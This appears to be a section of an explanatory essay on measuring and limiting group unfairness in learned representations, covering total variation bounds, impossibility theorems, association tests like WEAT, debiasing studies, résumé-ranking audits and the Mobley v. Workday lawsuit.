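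The proof assumes ideal training, whereas the X-ray networks seem to have encoded more about sex than their task required. Still, the result helps explain why removal has not brought consistent improvements in tests on data resembling the training data. Revealing its benefits requires test data without the misleading correlation.

Biased labels are one such case, because the aim is to predict the truth rather than the recorded label. In Jones and Glocker's experiments, mislabeling one group did that group little harm when the network could not easily identify its members, because they benefited from the correct labels in the other group. Removing sex from a résumé representation might similarly protect women from managers' biased ratings, if the removal is thorough.

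Removing a protected attribute does harm when the features, rather than the labels, mean different things in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues imagined a college whose applicants get weaker letters from their teachers if they are of one race. A model using a representation without race could not correct for this. Removing sex would do similar harm if a disease looks different in men and women.

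Jones and Glocker argue that a developer cannot tell from the training data which of these situations they face, because different causal explanations can fit the same records. The developer needs outside evidence, such as an independent check of the managers' ratings or a follow-up of students with weak letters. If the suspected shortcut is specific, such as a chest tube or a hospital's type of scanner, removing that feature is a smaller intervention than trying to remove everything correlated with race or sex.

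## How to judge the impact of a representation before any decision

An employer can calculate the selection rates of a finished résumé screener. The network that turns résumés into vectors selects nobody, so it has no selection rate and, strictly speaking, no disparate impact. One customer might use the vectors in a screener that selects both groups for interviews at nearly the same rate, and another in a screener that selects group B at half the rate of group A. The maker usually has to release the network before knowing what customers will build with it.

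Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a selection rate. The developer of a representation can calculate the largest gap between groups that any later classifier could produce, measure how well the vectors work for each group on sample tasks, or test whether the vectors associate certain ideas more strongly with some groups than with others.

### The largest possible gap

Suppose a very simple representation sorts applicants into four types and gives everyone of the same type the same vector.

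| Type | Share of group A | Share of group B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | +5 |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | −20 |

A screener that receives only the vector cannot distinguish people of the same type, so it can only choose which types to select. Selecting types 1 and 4 selects 50% of each group. Selecting types 1 and 2 selects 70% of A and 45% of B, a gap of 25 percentage points. No other rule has a larger gap, because this one selects every type that is more common in A and none that is more common in B.

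The largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the groups' representations:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = A) − P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = B)|, summed over every vector *z*.

To see that this limit holds for every classifier, let *h*(*z*) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that a classifier selects someone with vector *z*. Its selection-rate gap is

Σ *h*(*z*) × [P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = A) − P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = B)].

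The sum is largest when *h* is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. Each group's shares add up to 1, so the brackets sum to zero. The positive brackets therefore add up to TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Exchanging the groups gives the same limit for a gap in favor of B.

The rule with the largest gap is also the best way to guess someone's group, so TV equals 1 minus twice the lowest possible balanced error rate, the measure Feldman and colleagues used. In the example, that error rate is 37.5%. A probe with a low error rate therefore shows that a large gap is possible, but a high error rate doesn't rule one out, because a stronger probe might do better.

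For ordinary embeddings, the worst case is usually very bad. Parikh and colleagues' probes recovered sex from representations of chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. If a probe's selection-rate gap is at most *t* at every threshold, its AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − *t*)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.98 requires a gap of at least 80 percentage points at some threshold. Hospitals don't want disease detectors that sort patients by sex, so this worst case is a poor guide to how the representations will affect patients in normal use. It matters more when the maker of the representations does not trust the people who will use them.

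A small TV does not guarantee that a screener will pass the four-fifths rule either. If TV is 0.05, an employer might still interview 5% of A and nobody from B. If the higher selection rate is *a*, the lower is at least *a* − TV, so their ratio is certain to reach 0.8 only if *a* is at least 5 × TV. With a TV of 0.05, this certainty requires interviewing at least a quarter of the applicants from the group with the higher rate, which many employers do not do.

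### What no representation can guarantee

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a regulator could clean data once and then let anyone build fair classifiers from it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, call this "basically a futile effort". They distinguish users who want to discriminate, users who care only about accuracy, and users who look for a fair rule. Their main theorems concern users who want to discriminate, so the representation has to make every possible classifier built on it fair.

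The first result is that only a representation that gives everyone the same vector can guarantee demographic parity for every pool of applicants. In the example, the rule that selects types 1 and 4 treats the groups equally. But if another employer's advertisement attracts only type 1 applicants from A and only type 2 applicants from B, the same rule selects everyone from A and nobody from B. A similar pool exists for any rule that selects some vectors and rejects others.

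The proof allows any pool, even an unrealistic one. A maker can still guarantee a bound on the gap if the pool changes only a little. If each group's distribution of vectors moves by a total variation distance of at most η, no rule's gap can exceed TV + 2η. However, the maker cannot know η, because only the employer sees who applies.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regulator whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. This example is less convincing than the proof because demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' sizes does not affect it. The guarantee fails only if the branch attracts different kinds of people from each group than the regulator's data contain.

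The second result concerns equalized odds and does not require any change in the applicants. Suppose a representation can perfectly identify who would succeed as a nurse and who would succeed in sales. A malicious employer could then hire nurses with the sales classifier, or salespeople with the nursing classifier. If the representation guarantees equalized odds, each misuse must have equal error rates across groups.

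Let *r* be the share of good nurses who would also be good at sales, and *s* the share of everyone else who would be. Equal error rates mean that *r* and *s* are the same in both groups. Each group's base rate for sales is then *r* × (its nursing rate) + *s* × (1 − its nursing rate), so

(gap in sales base rates) = (*r* − *s*) × (gap in nursing base rates).

The opposite misuse gives a matching equation with two other shares, *u* and *v*:

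(gap in nursing base rates) = (*u* − *v*) × (gap in sales base rates).

Substituting one into the other shows that either both gaps are zero or (*r* − *s*)(*u* − *v*) = 1. All four shares lie between 0 and 1, so the product can be 1 only if the two jobs suit exactly the same people or if one job suits exactly the people the other does not. For any other pair of jobs, if the base rates differ for even one of them, no representation can both guarantee equalized odds and allow perfect predictions for the two jobs.

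Real representations never allow perfect predictions, so the theorem does not rule out approximate guarantees. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group criteria if the groups' base rates are equal, and can guarantee approximate versions if they differ. Matsui Smola and Smola find that a maker has to give up more fairness to keep the same predictive information as the base rates get further apart.

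A maker also cannot certify a representation by checking each number separately. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, but the two always match for people in A and never match for people in B. Either number alone gives no information about a person's group, but the two together determine it. Lechner and colleagues prove that adding a feature never helps against a malicious user, but may help or hurt when the user cares only about accuracy. In one of their examples, a new feature that is unrelated to group membership or to the outcome lets the classifier correct its only false positive in one group but not in the other, so error rates that were equal become unequal.

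### A limit with a stated confidence

Even if the applicant population never changes, a maker can only estimate TV from a sample. The estimate will tend to be too low if the maker trained the representation to look fair on that same sample. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that lets the maker choose a maximum selection-rate gap, ε, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ.

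1. Set aside some of the data. Use the rest to train a representation that keeps as much information as possible while appearing to respect the limit.
2. Train an adversary on the same data to predict people's group from their vectors.
3. Apply the adversary to the people set aside, and use a standard statistical test to calculate an upper bound on the gap in its predictions.
4. Release the representation if the bound is no higher than ε. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

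The method stops after one failure, because a maker who kept testing new candidates would eventually find one that passed by luck. The guarantee covers tasks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets about income and health, with δ set at 10% and 20 training runs for each limit. The method exceeded the limit in no more than about 10% of runs and returned a representation in at least 90%. Six earlier methods either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less accurately. One of them, FARE, also provides certificates, by allowing each vector only a limited set of values. Its certified limits were often several times larger than the gap the researchers wanted.

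These results are encouraging, though 20 runs are a coarse check. A method that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. Some of the permitted gaps were also very large, ranging from 16 to 48 percentage points in one dataset where the protected attribute was marital status.

The more serious weakness is in step 2. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the method uses a trained one. A customer with a stronger classifier could therefore exceed the limit, just as new classifiers beat Elazar and Goldberg's adversary. The limit also holds only if the customer's applicants come from the same population as the maker's data.

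All these calculations require the maker to know people's groups. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers social networks, where fewer than 30% of users may disclose their group. Its method infers the missing groups from users' features and connections, then makes the groups' vectors more alike. The paper also proves an upper bound on the difference between the groups' average scores, but part of the bound depends on how widely each group's vectors spread around that group's average. The bound therefore stays above zero even if the two groups are identical, and it may be much larger than the real difference.

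### Vectors that work worse for one group

Most customers do not intend to discriminate, so the maker of a representation may learn more from testing how well it works in ordinary tasks. It can work less well for one group because it fails to distinguish members of that group from each other.

Face recognition shows how this happens. A network turns each photograph into a vector, and the system reports a match if two vectors are closer than some threshold. Training moves the vectors of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. If the training data contain few faces from group B, the network may not learn to distinguish them well, and different people from B may end up with similar vectors. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, and the vectors of two different people are typically 1.4 apart in group A but only 1.1 apart in B. Many more pairs in B will fall below the threshold,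 so the system will mistake one person for another more often in B. Photographs with little detail in darker skin have a similar effect.

In 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the U.S. standards agency NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When the software decided whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data were at least partly responsible. Newer systems may have smaller gaps.

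If a strong and a weak candidate have the same vector, every later classifier based on the vector treats them alike. But vectors that separate group B's applicants badly don't always lead to fewer interviews for B. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the scores are calibrated. Group A's applicants are separated well, so half score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while half of B's score 0.6 and half score 0.4.

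| Threshold | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0% |

The same performance gap can favor B, have no effect on selection rates, or exclude B completely, depending on the threshold. Selective employers use high thresholds, so they are the most likely to exclude a group if the representation distinguishes poorly between its members.

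Results also differ greatly between tasks. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) turned records about people into text, computed vectors from the text with the language model Llama-3.1, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors for each of three tasks. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was about 8 percentage points for employment and for credit, but 30 points for income. The three datasets contain different people, and the text stated each person's sex, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the vectors alone. A classifier trained on the income records without a language model had a gap of 33 points, so most of the income gap seems to come from the data rather than from Llama's representation.

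A maker could test more tasks, but by Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem about finite checklists, passing any fixed set would not rule out a gap on another task. They also show that, under some further assumptions, the largest possible undetected difference shrinks as tests are added, provided the tests cover the directions in which people's data vary most. A varied set of tasks is therefore much more useful than several versions of the same one.

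### Association tests

An association test needs no task at all. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether a representation places some groups of words closer together than others. It was designed to reproduce a psychological test of people's implicit associations. To test for gender stereotypes about work, a researcher chooses lists of male words, female words, career words and family words. For each male or female word *w*, the researcher calculates

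*s*(*w*) = (average similarity of *w* to the career words) − (average similarity of *w* to the family words).

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is then

*d* = [average *s* of the male words − average *s* of the female words] / (standard deviation of *s* across all these words).

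Suppose two male words have values of 0.12 and 0.08, and two female words have values of 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.10 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.054, and *d* is about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. If every value were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.9. The score therefore measures how consistently the words differ, not whether the difference is large enough to affect a decision.

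Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts unfairness in later tasks. They computed word vectors with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and made the vectors more or less stereotyped. After each change, they measured the WEAT score again and trained a system on the new vectors, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They compared the WEAT scores with the systems' performance gaps across hundreds of models.

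No relationship held across the experiments. The clearest one appeared only with word2vec, in the pronoun task, which uses the same kinds of career words as WEAT. In the Spanish tests for gender bias, the only overall relationship was negative. The systems also differed before any changes. A fastText system detected hate speech aimed at men with 10 points higher precision than that aimed at women, while a word2vec system had 4 points lower precision for men.

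Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the application itself. This is sound advice because a later system learns its own weights, just as a probe does, and may not use the directions that an association test measures, or may use others that the test leaves out.

### Whether a repair carries over

Correcting stereotyped vectors might still help a maker's customers, even if the test scores predict little. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model that developers commonly fine-tune, or train further on labeled examples, for particular tasks. One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data covered more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations.

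The fine-tuned model correctly identified surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". Removing gender associations from the vectors before fine-tuning hardly changed this, however strong the correction was. The pattern across occupations was also much the same when the researchers started from random weights instead of RoBERTa's pretrained ones. The gaps mostly varied with the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data.

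These findings suggest that the employer's own data matter more than the maker's vectors. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps in the fine-tuned model barely changed. Equal numbers do not change how the biographies describe men and women, so an employer cannot rely on this correction either.

A model's original associations persist more clearly when customers use it without retraining it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four language models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations, such as a nurse or a farmer. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male, both by having the model continue the sentence and by asking it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was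 at least 0.94 for every model.

The correlation is so high partly because the researchers used the same sentences and measure both times, and Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim to show cause and effect. The correlation also describes the pattern of bias across occupations rather than its size. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked questions, although the correlation remained high. For other attributes, the correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

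Arzaghi and colleagues provide newer evidence that repairing a language model can carry over, at least a little, to a simple classifier that uses the model's vectors. They asked models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and retrained the models to give both answers similar probabilities. In Llama-3.1, the average difference between the probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The table shows how the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions changed in the classifier.

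| Task | Gap before the repair | Gap after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Income | 30.2 points | 29.9 points |
| Credit | 7.9 points | 7.3 points |

The repair removed about nine-tenths of the measured stereotype but only 1% of the gap in income predictions. The researchers also fine-tuned three repaired models as classifiers, and 23 of 27 fairness measures improved. Among the exceptions, Llama's gap on the credit task rose from 5 points to 12. The improvements were statistically significant overall and accuracy did not fall significantly, so the repair is worth making. However, it is unlikely to do much for an employer whose data already contain a large difference between groups.

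### Ranking résumés by similarity

Some hiring systems compute one vector for the job description and one for each résumé, rank the résumés by their similarity to the job description, and show the recruiter the top of the list. No classifier learns to reweight the vectors' features, so anything that moves a résumé's vector away from the job description's lowers its rank. An employer who interviews only the first ten people on a long list may reject someone because of a tiny difference in similarity.

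Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited this kind of system in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names associated with different races and sexes to more than 500 real résumés, then used several embedding models to compare the résumés with 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favored white names in 85.1% of the tests and female names in only 11.1%. They never favored the names of Black men over those of white men.

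The audit comes much closer to a hiring decision than WEAT does, because it uses the same similarity scores that determine the ranking. It does not measure the selection rates of real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their names. A model's maker could run the audit before release. Newer models may be biased in a different direction. Most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, although those models gave yes-or-no answers instead of comparing vectors.

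### *Mobley v. Workday*

A maker, a software vendor and an employer may each control part of a hiring system. An employer that uses a practice with an unjustified disparate impact is liable under Title VII whether it wrote the software or bought it. Courts have less often had to decide whether the software's supplier is also liable.

Derek Mobley sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday was not the employer for those jobs, but Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. In 2024, federal judge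 Rita Lin let the case go forward on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by having it screen out applicants.

On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the law could cover them because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim under federal disability law that the software screens people out using proxies for illness and disability, such as gaps in employment history. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. Allegations about Black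 applicants, women and people over 40 remain part of the lawsuit. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

Workday calls the claims false, saying that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The first point matters to whether Workday acted as the employers' agent, since a company that only sorts applications for a recruiter to read has taken over less of the employer's role than one that rejects people. The second point describes a blind model, which partly answers a claim of disparate treatment but does not answer one of disparate impact. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Such testing is more relevant to disparate impact, but results from one employer's applicants may not hold for another's.

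Even if Mobley wins, the result might not apply to a company that only supplies the embedding. Such a company has not agreed to screen anyone's applicants and may not know that a customer uses its vectors for hiring, so it would be hard to call it an employer's agent. Yet only that company can add missing data about a group or retrain the network. The employer knows who applied and chooses the threshold, but may receive only scores from its vendor, not the vectors. A vendor that screens for many employers often has both the scores and the applications, so it is best placed to compare selection rates for each job and notice when a representation works badly for one group.
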